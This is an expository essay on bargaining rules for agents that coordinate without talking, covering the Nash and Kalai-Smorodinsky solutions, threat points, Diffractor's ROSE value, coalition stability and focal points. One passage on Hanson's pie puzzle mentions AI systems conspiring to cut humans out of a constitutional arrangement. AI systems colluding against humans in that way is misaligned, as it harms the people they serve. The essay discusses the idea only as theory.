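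Suppose Alice and Bob both give Alice's utility a weight of 1, but Alice gives Bob's utility a weight of 1 and Bob gives it a weight of 3. Alice then spends half a unit on Bob's goal and Bob spends 4.5 units on it, so Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 4. If each had spent 2.5 units on Bob's goal, Alice would still have got 10, but Bob would have got 4.47.

The theorem doesn't determine which weights the agents should share. Oesterheld suggested scaling each agent's utility to have the same variance across the possible outcomes. In a related argument, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord showed in 2020 that, under strong assumptions about ignorance, this scaling gives everyone equal influence over a joint decision.

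Treutlein objects that it can leave an agent worse off than having no compromise. In his counterexample, two agents each have two actions, with these payoffs (agent 1's first):

| | Agent 2 takes its default action | Agent 2 takes its other action |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes its default action** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **Agent 1 takes its other action** | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

If the four outcomes are equally likely, both utilities have the same variance, so scaling leaves their relative weights unchanged. The sum of the utilities is highest when agent 1 takes its other action and agent 2 takes its default action, in which case agent 1 loses 1 and gets nothing in return.

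Scaling the utilities to have the same standard deviation before adding them would hurt Alice in this example, as the plain sum hurts Bob. If every amount the two might spend on each goal is equally likely, Bob's utility gets 2.5 times the weight of Alice's. Each of them then spends 3.125 units on his goal, which gives him 5 and leaves her with 8.75 instead of the 10 she would have had alone.

An updateless agent might accept a loss in some situations in return for gains in others. Treutlein replies that even this agent has prior beliefs and will join the compromise only if those beliefs lead it to expect a gain.

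### The Nash bargaining solution

John Nash's rule, published in 1950, avoids this problem by starting from the disagreement point. If the disagreement payoffs are d₁ and d₂, it picks the feasible outcome with payoffs u₁ and u₂ that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

considering only outcomes in which neither agent does worse than at the disagreement point. Alice and Bob should then each spend about 1.85 units on Bob's goal. That leaves Alice spending 8.15 of her units on her own goal, and Bob spending 3.15 of his on hers. Alice gets 11.31 and Bob gets 3.84, so both gain.

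Nash derived his rule from conditions, or axioms, that he thought any solution should meet. Treutlein lists four that most bargaining rules share:

1. No agent gets less than its disagreement payoff.
2. The outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
3. Changing the zero point or the units of an agent's utility does not change the outcome.
4. Swapping the agents' labels just swaps their payoffs.

These axioms don't pick out a single rule. The usual fifth axiom is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some outcomes disappear but the chosen one is still available, and the disagreement point stays the same, the choice shouldn't change.

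The proof for two agents is short. It assumes that the agents can mix outcomes by using a lottery.

1. Change the zero points and units so that each agent gets 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at the outcome with the highest product. The third axiom allows this.
2. No feasible outcome now has payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small probability and the (1, 1) outcome the rest would have a product above 1.
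3. Imagine a larger problem containing every pair of payoffs that adds up to at most 2. It treats the agents alike, so the second and fourth axioms require the outcome (1, 1).
4. The original problem is this larger one with some outcomes removed. Since (1, 1) is still available, the fifth axiom requires it here too.

The axioms don't involve offers or replies, so an agent can apply them alone. The third axiom especially helps agents who have no common units.

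However, Treutlein points out that the fourth axiom ignores how much each agent contributes, which seems relevant to fairness. The fifth is also controversial. *Bargaining* (2023), an article in *Games & Economic Behavior*, splits it into parts, replaces the disputed ones, and arrives at two other rules that gradually diverge from Nash's.

Without the fourth axiom, the agents could also maximize (u₁ − d₁)^α (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − α) for some α between 0 and 1. In the lopsided demand game, which has 7 units of gain to share, A gets 3 + 7α, or 7.67 if α is 2/3. The remaining axioms don't determine α, so an agent that uses anything other than 1/2 needs a further fact about the two sides to justify it.

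### Taking account of what each agent could have had

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule in 1975 that compares each agent's gain with the most it could have gained. If U₁ and U₂ are the agents' best possible payoffs, the solution is the efficient outcome at which

(u₁ − d₁) / (u₂ − d₂) = (U₁ − d₁) / (U₂ − d₂).

Alice's best possible payoff is 15, if both spend everything on her goal. Bob's is √20 + √10, or about 7.63. These would be gains of 5 for Alice and 4.47 for Bob. The efficient outcome with gains in that ratio gives Alice 10.96 and Bob 4.02.

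The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule replaces the independence axiom with one about improvements. If new outcomes raise one agent's best possible payoff but not the other's, the first agent shouldn't end up with less. Suppose that every outcome in which Bob gets more than 5 is removed. The Nash solution doesn't change. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, Bob's payoff falls to 3.73 and Alice's rises to 11.53, even though neither rule would have chosen any of the removed outcomes.

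Treutlein considers all feasible outcomes when finding each agent's best possible payoff. Another common version considers only outcomes where neither agent does worse than at the disagreement point. Alice could then gain at most 2.5 and Bob at most 1.31, and the solution gives Alice 11.30 and Bob 3.85, almost the same as Nash's.

Two agents can make incompatible demands even if both of their designers use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because the designers may choose different versions of it. In the lopsided demand game, the first version gives A about 5.88 and B about 4.12, while the second gives A 6.5 and B 3.5. If A's designer uses the second version and B's designer uses the first, the agents' demands add up to about 10.62.

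Treutlein prefers the Nash solution, partly because of a case with three agents. The first two share a goal and the third has a different one. Without cooperating, they get 2, 2 and 1. If they cooperate, they can divide one extra unit between the two goals. Each agent could gain at most 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the unit equally between the goals, giving 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Treutlein thinks this is wrong, because if the first two agents had wanted different things, it would have given each of the three agents a third of the unit.

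If the shared goal gets a share s of the extra unit, the Nash solution maximizes s × s × (1 − s). The maximum is at s = 2/3, which gives payoffs of 2.67, 2.67 and 1.33. Treutlein's text gives the third agent's payoff as 2.3, but this must be a slip, since the third agent would then gain 1.3 from a surplus of 1.

The Nash solution also has the drawback of rewarding a program for copying itself before the division. If n agents share one goal and a single agent has another, the shared goal gets n/(n + 1) of the surplus. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the shared goal would still get half. This difference doesn't help to choose between the rules when there are only two agents with different goals.

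A third rule, which Kalai proposed in 1977, keeps the agents' gains in a fixed ratio. With a ratio of one to one, both gain the same amount. Unlike Nash's rule, this rule never leaves either agent worse off when more outcomes become available. But "the same amount" only makes sense if both agents' gains are measured in common units.

The rules give these results for Alice and Bob:

| Rule | Alice | Bob |
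|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 10.00 | 3.16 |
| Plain sum | 14.00 | 2.00 |
| Sum scaled by standard deviation | 8.75 | 5.00 |
| Nash | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, all outcomes counted | 10.96 | 4.02 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, mutual gains only | 11.30 | 3.85 |
| Equal gains | 10.89 | 4.05 |

### From payoffs to actions

A bargaining rule selects payoffs, but agents have to choose actions, and different combinations of actions can give the same payoffs. Negotiators can specify the actions in their agreement, but agents who don't talk may choose actions from different combinations.

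In an example from Treutlein, each of two agents produces payoffs for itself and the other that add up to 1, and both get 0 without a compromise. The Nash solution gives each agent a total of 1. They can reach it if each produces 0.5 for both, or if each produces 2 for itself and −1 for the other. If one agent follows the first plan and the other follows the second, the one following the first gets −0.5, which is less than it would get without a compromise, and the other gets 2.5.

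Treutlein doesn't expect this to happen often. The even plan stands out, and the problem arises only if both agents' frontiers have straight sections with the same slope. It doesn't arise for Alice and Bob, because Bob's diminishing returns leave them only one way to reach each efficient outcome.

The agents may also disagree slightly about the facts. The Nash solution changes only a little when the feasible payoffs or the disagreement point change a little, so Alice and Bob lose hardly anything if they calculate it from slightly different estimates. But in the demand game, if Alice demands 6.5 and Bob demands 3.51, the total is over 10 and they lose the whole gain.

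### Taking turns

The best-known argument for the Nash solution that doesn't rely on its axioms comes from Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of negotiation. In a common version, one agent makes an offer. If the other accepts, they carry it out. If not, the talks may end for good, and otherwise the agent who rejected the offer makes the next one. *Alternating-Offer Bargaining Games over the Gaussian Interference Channel* (2010) applies this model to two users of a radio channel, either of whom might respond to a rejection by leaving to negotiate with a third user.

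In the lopsided demand game, let p be the chance of a breakdown after each rejection. Suppose A's offers always give A a share of x, and B's offers always give A a share of y. Each agent offers just enough for the other to accept, so

- 10 − x = (1 − p)(10 − y), since B gets nothing if the talks break down;
- y = 3p + (1 − p)x, since A gets 3 if they do.

If p is 0.1, A gets about 6.68 when it makes the first offer and 6.32 when B does. As p approaches zero, both figures approach 6.5.

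The same limit appears in other bargaining problems because the two offers always have equal Nash products. The second equation can be written as y − 3 = (1 − p)(x − 3). Combining this with the first gives (x − 3)(10 − x) = (y − 3)(10 − y). The offers lie on either side of the outcome with the highest product. They get closer together as the risk of a breakdown shrinks, so both approach that outcome. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky established the connection with the Nash solution in 1986.

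The result depends on the details of the talks. If B's rejections are twice as likely as A's to end the talks, and both risks are very small, A gets about 7.67. This matches the Nash solution with α equal to 2/3, so the procedure determines the weight that the axioms left open. If the agents face a loss from delay instead of a risk of breakdown, the more patient one gets the larger share.

When A and B choose simultaneously in a logical sense, neither can reject an offer and wait for the next one. They could each imagine such a negotiation and act on the result, but they would have to imagine the same one. If A imagines that B's rejections are twice as risky as A's own and demands 7.67, while B imagines equal risks and demands 3.5, their demands clash.

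Treutlein hopes that a theory of bargaining without interaction would give results similar to those of the ordinary theory, and he finds some encouragement in Oesterheld's 2019 work. Oesterheld's simulation program is from the same year, but the designer chooses the division.

Some economists doubt that taking turns is a good model even of ordinary negotiation. Tyson (2004), in *Iterative Dominance and Sequential Bargaining*, objects that the procedure determines who has bargaining power. An agent whose turn it is can make an offer that the other can refuse only by destroying part of the gain. Real negotiators rarely have to wait their turn, and if they do take turns, this may just be a convention to avoid talking at once.

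In Tyson's own model, the agents decide simultaneously at each of a series of moments whether to sign one of the possible agreements. Their wish to avoid delay can sometimes determine which one they sign. Suppose two agents disagree about which of two agreements is better, and at the final deadline at least one of them would rather have no agreement than accept the one it dislikes. Tyson reasons backward from the deadline. At earlier moments, the wish to avoid waiting may make exactly one agreement acceptable to both, and they sign it immediately.

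But Tyson has to exclude cases in which, at the deadline, both agents prefer either alternative to no agreement. In those cases they still face an ordinary bargaining problem, and delay costs can't solve it because no time is left. A and B are in this position from the start, since they have to choose among many splits that both prefer to a clash.

### Making demands at the same time

Nash proposed a model without turns in 1953. Two agents make simultaneous demands, as in the demand game. But slight uncertainty about which demands are compatible makes their expected payoffs taper off, rather than drop suddenly to the disagreement point, when the demands exceed the limit. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, describes this as smoothing the game.

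Suppose A demands x and B demands y, but they aren't sure whether there are exactly 10 units to divide. The probability P that their demands are compatible falls steeply but smoothly as x + y passes 10. A's expected gain over the disagreement point is (x − 3)P, and B's is yP.

Suppose the agents demand 9 and 1, and P is close to 1 but would fall by 0.02 if either asked for 0.1 more. If A asked for more, it would gain about 0.1 when the demands were compatible, but it would also add a 2 percent risk of losing its gain of 6, an expected loss of 0.12. B would risk only its gain of 1, an expected loss of 0.02. So B should raise its demand and A should lower its own. The demands are stable only when both agents have the same amount to lose, meaning that x − 3 = y. As the uncertainty shrinks, the total approaches 10 and the demands approach 6.5 and 3.5. In problems where the payoffs aren't simply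 units, the same reasoning leads to the outcome with the highest Nash product.

This argument doesn't depend on offers, replies or delays, so more of it still applies when A and B choose simultaneously in a logical sense. But it still assumes that one demand can change while the other stays fixed. Suppose A believes that for every extra unit it demanded, B would demand half a unit less, while B believes that A wouldn't react at all. A then expects an increase in its own demand to raise the total only half as much as B expects from an equal increase. The demands settle where A's gain is twice B's, at about 7.67 and 2.33.

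If both agents expect the same reaction from each other, and neither expects the other to give way completely, they still reach 6.5 and 3.5. So the smoothed game supports the Nash solution when the agents' beliefs about the link are symmetric. It doesn't determine what they should do if each expects the other to be the one that gives way.

Other models with simultaneous demands support other rules. In Dekel (1990), *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, agents whose first demands clash get a second chance to agree, but a payoff in the second round is worth only a fraction δ of the same payoff in the first. The game has very many equilibria, which Dekel narrows down by assuming that the agents draw conclusions from a refusal. An agent that turns down a payoff now must be planning to demand enough in the second round to make up for the delay, so the other agent should expect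 a tough demand and give in to it.

In the ordinary demand game, where both agents get nothing if they never agree, this reasoning rules out any immediate split that gives an agent 10δ units or less. For example, each agent must get more than 4 units if δ is 0.4, and more than 4.9 if δ is 0.49. Once δ reaches 0.5, no immediate efficient agreement remains, so agents this patient waste some of the gain. When the agents are equally patient, the last efficient outcome left as δ rises is a slightly modified Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

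Dekel calls this only qualified support for the rule. With a third round, a refusal no longer shows whether an agent plans to hold out in the second round or the third. In a small example, the argument rules out a one-sided agreement when there are two rounds, but that agreement becomes stable again when there are three.

Dutta builds on Schelling's idea that bargainers gain by making it hard to back down. When two agents make incompatible demands, each can stick to its demand or accept what the other has left for it. An agent that accepts also suffers a penalty, which increases with the amount it concedes. A politician who retreats from a public demand, for instance, may lose votes. If neither agent concedes, they wait and make new demands.

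Suppose the agents have 10 units to divide, a delay of one round reduces the value of a payoff by 10 percent, and an agent that concedes incurs a penalty of 10 for every unit conceded. They are about to agree on 9 for A and 1 for B, but B demands 1.05 instead. If A sticks to its demand, it can expect to lose 0.9 by waiting for the old agreement. If it concedes, it loses only 0.55, which is the 0.05 units plus a penalty of 0.5, so A concedes. B would incur the same penalty by conceding but would lose only 0.1 by waiting, so it holds firm and gets 1.05. At 5 and 5, neither agent can win a concession this way, because any increase small enough for the other to accept is too small for the agent to insist on.

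Dutta considers agents who know each other well enough to avoid needless delay. If they are equally patient and face equal concession costs of 1 per unit, each can get between 3.33 and 6.67 units. If the costs are 10 per unit, the range narrows to between 4.76 and 5.24. As the costs increase without limit, the only remaining outcome is the one that Kalai's 1977 rule selects. The ratio of the agents' gains depends on each agent's patience and concession costs.

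Different bargaining rules can produce very different divisions. In an example that Dutta takes from Kalai, two people divide 100 chips, which the first can exchange for $3 each and the second for $1 each. If they are equally patient and have equal concession costs, the limit of Dutta's model gives the first person 25 chips and the second 75, so each gets $75. The Nash solution gives each person 50 chips, worth $150 to the first and $50 to the second.

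At this limit, conceding is so costly that the agents are almost completely committed to their demands in each round. Nash's smoothed game is also very close to a game with complete commitment. Adding slight uncertainty about which demands are compatible leads to Nash's rule, while adding a small opening for concessions leads to Kalai's, so a designer can't choose between the two rules just by observing that A and B commit to their demands. Dutta's model also needs each agent to see the other's demand before deciding whether to concede, and it uses the cost of conceding to compare the agents' gains. A and B have no chance to see each other's demands and then concede, and they face no cost of conceding unless someone builds one in.

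de Jonge, in *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces*, starts from yet another assumption, that the agents have a limited list of possible offers. He models their decisions about how far to concede as a game, and his approach favors the sum of the agents' utilities. A sum can make sense for an agent that expects to face the same problem many times and to be on each side equally often. An agent that was Alice half the time and Bob half the time would average 8 under the plain sum and about 7.58 under the Nash solution, assuming that a unit of utility was worth the same to it in both roles. But if Bob bargains only once and knows that he is Bob, the plain sum still gives him 2 when he could have had 3.16 on his own.

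## Setting what happens when someone stays out

The 3.16 that Bob could have had on his own depends on the prediction that, without a compromise, Alice would spend all 10 of her units on her own goal. That is easy to believe because it is both the best she can do for herself and the worst she can do to Bob. In many games these are different actions, and the disagreement point depends on which one an agent would take.

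Negotiators can find out what happens when someone stays out, because talks break down at a particular moment and each side then acts. When A and B choose simultaneously in a logical sense, there is no such moment. If they are perfectly linked, A can't stay out of a compromise alone, since its staying out means that B does too. If they compromise, neither sees what would have happened otherwise. The designer still needs a baseline payoff for each agent to measure their gains against.

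### What to count as no deal

Treutlein considers the Nash equilibrium a plausible choice, because it is what the agents would do if their decisions weren't linked. It works well in his model of distant agents, where payoffs are additive, so what Bob gets from Alice's choice doesn't depend on what anyone else does. Each agent then has a best action for its own goal whatever the others do, so there is only one equilibrium unless some actions tie for best.

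Other games have several Nash equilibria. Chicken has two lopsided equilibria and one in which each agent swerves with probability 1/2 and expects a payoff of 2. If the disagreement point is 4 for A and 1 for B, the agents have nothing left to bargain over, because that outcome is already efficient. If it is 2 each, the Nash bargaining solution is for both to swerve and get 3 each. So a designer who wants to use a Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point has to select one first, which is the problem the bargaining rule was supposed to solve.

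The designer could instead use the payoff that each agent can guarantee itself, which is 1 in Chicken. This requires no prediction about the other agent, but it assumes that the other would minimize the agent's payoff even if doing so greatly reduced its own.

In a third answer, from Nash's 1953 paper, the agents choose the disagreement point strategically. Each names the action it will take if there is no agreement, and the Nash solution then divides the gains over the payoffs those actions would produce. The threat point is a disagreement point from which neither agent could improve its final share by naming a different action. In Chicken, both agents name daring, so the threat point is the crash. If A named swerving while B named daring, the disagreement point would be 1 for A and 4 for B, and A would end up with 1 instead of 3.

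In Chicken it makes no difference whether the agents start from the crash, the guaranteed minimums or the equilibrium in which they randomize. All three treat the agents alike and lead to mutual swerving. The choice of starting point matters more when one agent can do more damage than the other.

### How a threat moves the division

Suppose that in the lopsided demand game, B has a button that lowers A's payoff by 10 and B's own by 1, and B can press it along with any demand. If B would leave the button alone after a clash, the disagreement point is still 3 for A and 0 for B, and the Nash solution still gives them 6.5 and 3.5. If B instead names "demand 10 and press the button" as its action when there is no deal, the disagreement point becomes −7 for A and −1 for B. The Nash solution then gives A 2 and B 8, so each gains 9 over the disagreement point.

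B has gained 4.5 units from a button it never presses, and A now gets less from an agreement than the 3 units it would have got from an ordinary clash.

If A's disagreement payoff is d₁ and B's is d₂, A's share of the 10 units is

5 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

B therefore gains from any threat that would hurt A more than it would hurt B. Carrying out the threat here would lower A's payoff by 10 and B's by only 1, and B gains half the difference.

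Treutlein gives an example in which the agents have ordinary actions and no special button. A chooses the row and B the column:

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

The bottom row is always better for A, and B's best reply to it is the center column, so the Nash equilibrium gives each agent 3. With that as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is top left, which gives each agent 4.

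B can do better by threatening to play right, which would give B 1 less than center and A 6 less. A can't improve its position by threatening the top row, so the threat point is −3 for A and 2 for B. The Nash solution now gives A 2.5 and B 4.75. They reach it if A plays top while B plays center three-quarters of the time and left the rest of the time. A gets less than the 3 it would have got in the Nash equilibrium without an agreement.

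Guaranteed minimums are even worse for A. A can guarantee −3 by playing bottom, and B can guarantee 3 by playing center. From those payoffs, the Nash solution gives A 2 and B 5:

| Disagreement point | Payoffs there | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Threat point | −3, 2 | 2.5, 4.75 |
| Guaranteed minimums | −3, 3 | 2, 5 |

No way of playing this game gives both agents the minimums in the last row at once. To hold A down to −3, B has to play right, and then B gets 2, not 3. The threat point at least consists of payoffs that the agents could end up with together.

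The theory of linked choices doesn't rule out outcomes shaped by threats either. Treutlein proves that the Nash bargaining solution computed from a threat point is a dependency equilibrium, even when it gives an agent less than its Nash equilibrium payoff.

### Whether to take threats seriously

Nash supported the threat point with further axioms. One of them requires that an agent never gain from having fewer strategies, but a driver in Chicken does gain from having no steering wheel if the other driver knows about it. The pseudonymous author Diffractor blames a similar axiom for the power of threats in a related rule for agents who can pay each other. The axiom treats an agent that chooses to be dangerous like one that can't help it. A might reasonably give up a lot to an opponent whose button is jammed and will go off after any clash, but nothing to one who could leave the button alone.

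Treutlein has two doubts about measuring gains from a threat. The agent making the threat has to be able to commit to it, and people often can't. He also finds it reasonable that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, so if B threatens to press the button, A should measure its gains from some other point. He expects threats to matter even less to agents who never communicate, though he isn't sure how these considerations apply to them.

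However, A has to recognize threats to refuse them. Pressing the button is a threat if B would leave it alone by default, but if B would press it by default, leaving it alone is a favor, and B can fairly ask for something in return. Treutlein cites Stuart Armstrong for the point that the difference between extortion and trade depends on which default one assumes. A rule against threats can't determine the default, because A needs a default to apply the rule.

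Diffractor at first suggested a fallback in which each agent's action is its best reply to the other's, so that neither acts just to hurt the other. The fallback could be a correlated equilibrium, but most games have many of these, and Diffractor had no principled way to choose a fair one.

### The ROSE value

In 2022 Diffractor proposed another way to make threats less profitable, the ROSE value. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction". The rule brings back an imaginary first mover and averages over who it is. In the basic version, the agents can pay each other in units that both value equally. If A moves first, the reasoning goes as follows:

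1. A fixes a strategy. Left alone, B would reply with whatever was best for B.
2. A pays B just enough to choose the reply with the highest total payoff instead. A's take is that total minus the most B could have got for itself.
3. A picks the strategy that makes its take as large as possible. Call this amount E₁.
4. B then proposes that they both switch to the actions with the highest total of all, M. B makes sure that A still gets E₁ and keeps the remainder, M − E₁.

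If B moves first, B gets E₂ by the same reasoning and A gets M − E₂. The ROSE value is the average of the two cases, which gives

- (M + E₁ − E₂)/2 to A;
- (M + E₂ − E₁)/2 to B.

In the lopsided demand game without the button, M is 10. If A moves first, it demands everything. B can't get anything by resisting, so A's take is 10. If B moves first and demands everything, A can still get 3 by clashing. B has to give A that much to get it to give way, so B's take is 7. The ROSE value is therefore 6.5 for A and 3.5 for B, the same as the Nash solution.

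If B has its button back, moves first and presses it, A loses 10 units whatever A does next. This lowers what A could get for itself by 10 and the highest possible total by 11, because B also loses 1 unit. B's share would fall from 7 to 6, so B does better not to press the button. The ROSE value stays at 6.5 and 3.5, whereas the threat point led to 2 and 8.

Diffractor proves that this works in general. If every agent receives buttons that destroy any amount of the others' payoffs, up to some limit, without reducing its own payoff, the ROSE value doesn't change. No agent gets less than it could guarantee itself, and the payoffs always add up to the highest possible total.

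Diffractor also argues that when one agent acts and the other can only pay, the ROSE value is the only division that is efficient, resists these buttons, ignores duplicate actions, respects guaranteed minimums and never leaves the acting agent worse off for gaining options. Diffractor had no equally satisfying argument for the case where both agents can act.

The theorem covers only buttons that do the same damage whatever the other agent does. Suppose B can wire its button to go off only if the demands clash. When B moves first, it demands 10 and arms the button. A can get 0 by asking for nothing or −7 by clashing, so B no longer has to offer A anything to give way. B's take rises from 7 to 10, and the ROSE value becomes 5 each, which means the threat has gained B 1.5 units.

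This is still much less than B would gain at the threat point. A stronger button wouldn't help B, because A can always escape by asking for nothing. If the button destroyed 1,000 units, the ROSE value would still be 5 each, while at the threat point A would hand over all 10 units and another 493. Diffractor acknowledges that conditional threats still benefit the threatener, but argues that the benefit depends on how much the threatener stands to gain rather than on how much harm it can do. If both agents become very good at making such threats, the result approaches a coin flip over which of them gets its way completely.

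Conditional threats are the natural kind of threat for programs that read each other. For example, one program demanded 10 whenever it met a program with a different text. Diffractor later reported a replacement that provably handles conditional threats, though it still needed a lot of work.

A reader raised a different objection, about a baker who has already baked a loaf and can hand it over or throw it away. He gains nothing by throwing it away, so by the ROSE value the customer owes him about a cent. If they had settled the price before he spent $1 on ingredients, she would have had to offer a little over $1. An updateless customer might pay what she would have agreed to then, but she and the baker would both have to reason from that earlier point.

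The answer also depends on how the designer describes the sale. In a game where the sale goes through only if both name the same price, the ROSE value is halfway between zero and what the loaf is worth to her. Two designers who use the ROSE value could therefore demand very different prices for the same loaf.

If the agents can't pay each other, the calculation needs an imaginary currency whose exchange rate depends on the outcome being considered, so a bargaining problem may have several ROSE points. Diffractor suggests that the agents could bargain again over which one to use, since each round should leave less to argue about. A commenter replied that this only shifts the dispute to the new round of bargaining, where one obstinate agent can still threaten to ruin everything.

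### Ten agents and a pie

With three or more agents, a group can stay out together. In the pie problem on Yudkowsky's 2009 list, which he got from the economist Robin Hanson, ten people vote on how to divide a pie, and six of them agree to take 1/6 each and leave the other four with nothing.

Two of the six then approach the four who were left out and propose a new majority, in which the two get 1/4 each and the four get 1/8 each. All six gain, since the two had 1/6 each and the four had nothing. But now two of the agents with 1/8 can approach the four who have just lost everything and propose 1/6 each, which is also better for all six. The pie is then divided as it was at the start, but among different agents, so the process can repeat forever.

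Game theorists describe the problem using the core, which is the set of feasible outcomes that are coalitionally stable, meaning that no group can make all its members better off by acting on its own. With two agents, the only smaller groups are the individual agents, so the core can be large. In the lopsided demand game without the button, the core contains every efficient split that gives A at least 3.

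Hanson's game has an empty core. Under any division of the pie, the six agents with the smallest shares have at most 6/10 of it between them. Those six are a majority, so they can vote themselves the whole pie. If they split the gain of at least 4/10 equally, each gets at least 1/15 more than before. Even when the pie is divided equally among all the agents, any six can raise their shares from 1/10 to 1/6.

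Hanson used the puzzle to suggest that AI systems living under a constitution with humans couldn't conspire to cut the humans out, because other conspiracies would always outbid theirs, so the original constitution would stay in place. Yudkowsky didn't intend to rely on this, but he wanted a theory of what such agents would do.

Some of his readers thought that the agents would foresee the endless bidding and settle for a tenth each. The core doesn't account for this foresight, because it rules out any division that a group could gain by leaving, even if the group wouldn't last. If the ten are exact copies, they can't pick out six without something like the numbers on the letters in the telegram game. Once they have numbers, agents 1 to 6 can form a majority, and the others can start bidding against them.

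### When a compromise loses some of its members

Distant agents that rely on similarity can also form smaller groups. Treutlein sees nothing to stop them from cooperating with only some of those who reason as they do, so he wants a compromise to be stable. The Nash solution isn't always stable. In one of his examples, each of three agents chooses among three options, and each option produces payoffs for all three agents:

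| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Agent 2** | 0, 3, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
| **Agent 3** | 0, 0, 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

An agent's total payoff is the sum of what it receives from all three agents' choices. If each agent chooses what is best for itself, each gets 3, which is both the Nash equilibrium outcome and the threat point. In the Nash bargaining solution, agents 1 and 2 divide their efforts between options 2 and 3, while agent 3 chooses option 1. Agents 1 and 2 then get 4.33 each, and agent 3 gets 5.67.

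Agent 3 gains the most, although it does nothing for the others. Agents 1 and 2 would do better to leave it out, because if they both choose option 2, they get 5 each whatever agent 3 does. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has the same defect, because agent 3's best possible payoff is higher than theirs. A stable outcome exists in which agents 1 and 2 get 5 each and agent 3 gets 3.

In other games, what a group can get by leaving depends on how the outsiders respond. The most cautious assumption is that they will do whatever is worst for the group. Leaving is then least attractive, so the core is largest. Treutlein proves, using a 1967 theorem by Herbert Scarf, that with additive payoffs this core is never empty. He also proves this under a milder assumption that excludes threats, where outsiders take only actions that could be part of an efficient compromise within some group. Neither result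 applies to the pie, because payoffs there aren't additive, since one agent's vote is worth nothing to another unless enough others vote the same way.

If the outsiders respond by playing their Nash equilibrium strategies, the core can be empty even with additive payoffs. In Treutlein's example, agent 3 benefits when the other two fail to cooperate:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
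| **Agent 1** | 5, 0, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| **Agent 2** | 0, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 0 | 3, 3, 6 |
| **Agent 3** | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium everyone chooses option 1, and the payoffs are 5, 5 and 15. If agents 1 and 2 choose option 3 instead, all three do better, with 6, 6 and 17. But agents 1 and 2 can get 8 each by forming a group and choosing option 2, which leaves agent 3 with only the 5 it produces for itself.

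No outcome is stable here. Agent 3 will leave if it gets less than 15, because it expects the others to go back to option 1. Agents 1 and 2 will each leave if they get less than 5, and they will leave together if both get less than 8. So one of them needs at least 8 and the other at least 5, for a total of at least 13. But if agent 3 gets 15, they can get at most about 12.67 between them.

Treutlein takes this as a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. Agent 3's claim to 15 assumes that the other two won't cooperate with each other, though they have every reason to. He proposes instead that an agent's disagreement payoff be the most it can produce for itself plus the least each of the others might give it while taking part in an efficient compromise within some group, which may or may not include the agent. In the second example, each agent's disagreement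 payoff is then 5. Agent 3 can no longer insist on 15, and the outcome with 8, 8 and 5 becomes both acceptable and stable.

He says this disagreement point leads to a stable bargaining solution, but his own examples show that the Nash solution can still be unstable. In the second game, where the disagreement point is 5 each, the Nash solution gives the agents 7, 7 and 11, but agents 1 and 2 can leave and get 8 each. In the first game, the proposed disagreement point is 3 each, the same as the Nash equilibrium, so the Nash solution is as unstable as before. When payoffs are additive and outsiders respond as he assumes, the proposal does ensure that at least one stable outcome exists and that every stable outcome gives each agent at least its disagreement payoff.

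Treutlein also mentions that starting from a disagreement point already in the core does make the Nash solution stable. But all the agents together count as a group too, so they can't improve on an outcome in the core for everyone. A designer who chooses such a point has therefore already chosen how to divide the gains.

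## Getting both agents to use the same rule without talking

An agent gets the division its rule selects only if the other agent uses the same rule and the same disagreement point. Suppose Alice maximizes the plain sum of the payoffs while Bob follows the Nash solution. Alice spends half a unit on Bob's goal, which is worth 1 to him. Bob spends 1.85 of his units on his own goal, which is worth another 1.92 to him, and the other 3.15 on Alice's. She ends up with 12.65 and he with 2.92, less than the 3.16 he would have had without cooperating.

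Other mismatches do less harm. Of the rules compared earlier, the plain sum is best for Alice and the sum scaled by standard deviation is best for Bob. If each follows the rule they like best, Alice gets 11.38 and Bob gets 3.5. Both still gain, although Alice could have had 11.94 without reducing Bob's payoff. The mismatch does little harm because their payoffs are additive.

In the lopsided demand game, by contrast, the agents lose all 7 units of gain if A uses equal gains and B uses equal shares. If each instead used the rule that favors the other, A would demand 5 and B would demand 3.5, leaving only 1.5 units unclaimed. But A prefers that both use equal gains, and B prefers that both use equal shares.

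### Focal points

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people can often coordinate without talking by finding a solution that stands out to both of them, which he called a focal point. Two army commanders who want to halt without a battle may both stop at the same river, even if this leaves one of them with more land. Each stops there because he expects the other to expect him to. In one of Schelling's informal experiments, 42 people tried to match a partner by choosing heads or tails, and 36 chose heads.

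Schelling thought this could also work when the focal point favors one side, as long as the conflict is small compared with the gains from agreeing. He wrote that a rational player "can discipline himself to accept the lesser share", since holding out for more would mean getting nothing.

*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) distinguishes focal points based on payoffs, such as an equal split, from those based on labels, such as the word "heads". A bargaining rule would have to be a focal point based on payoffs.

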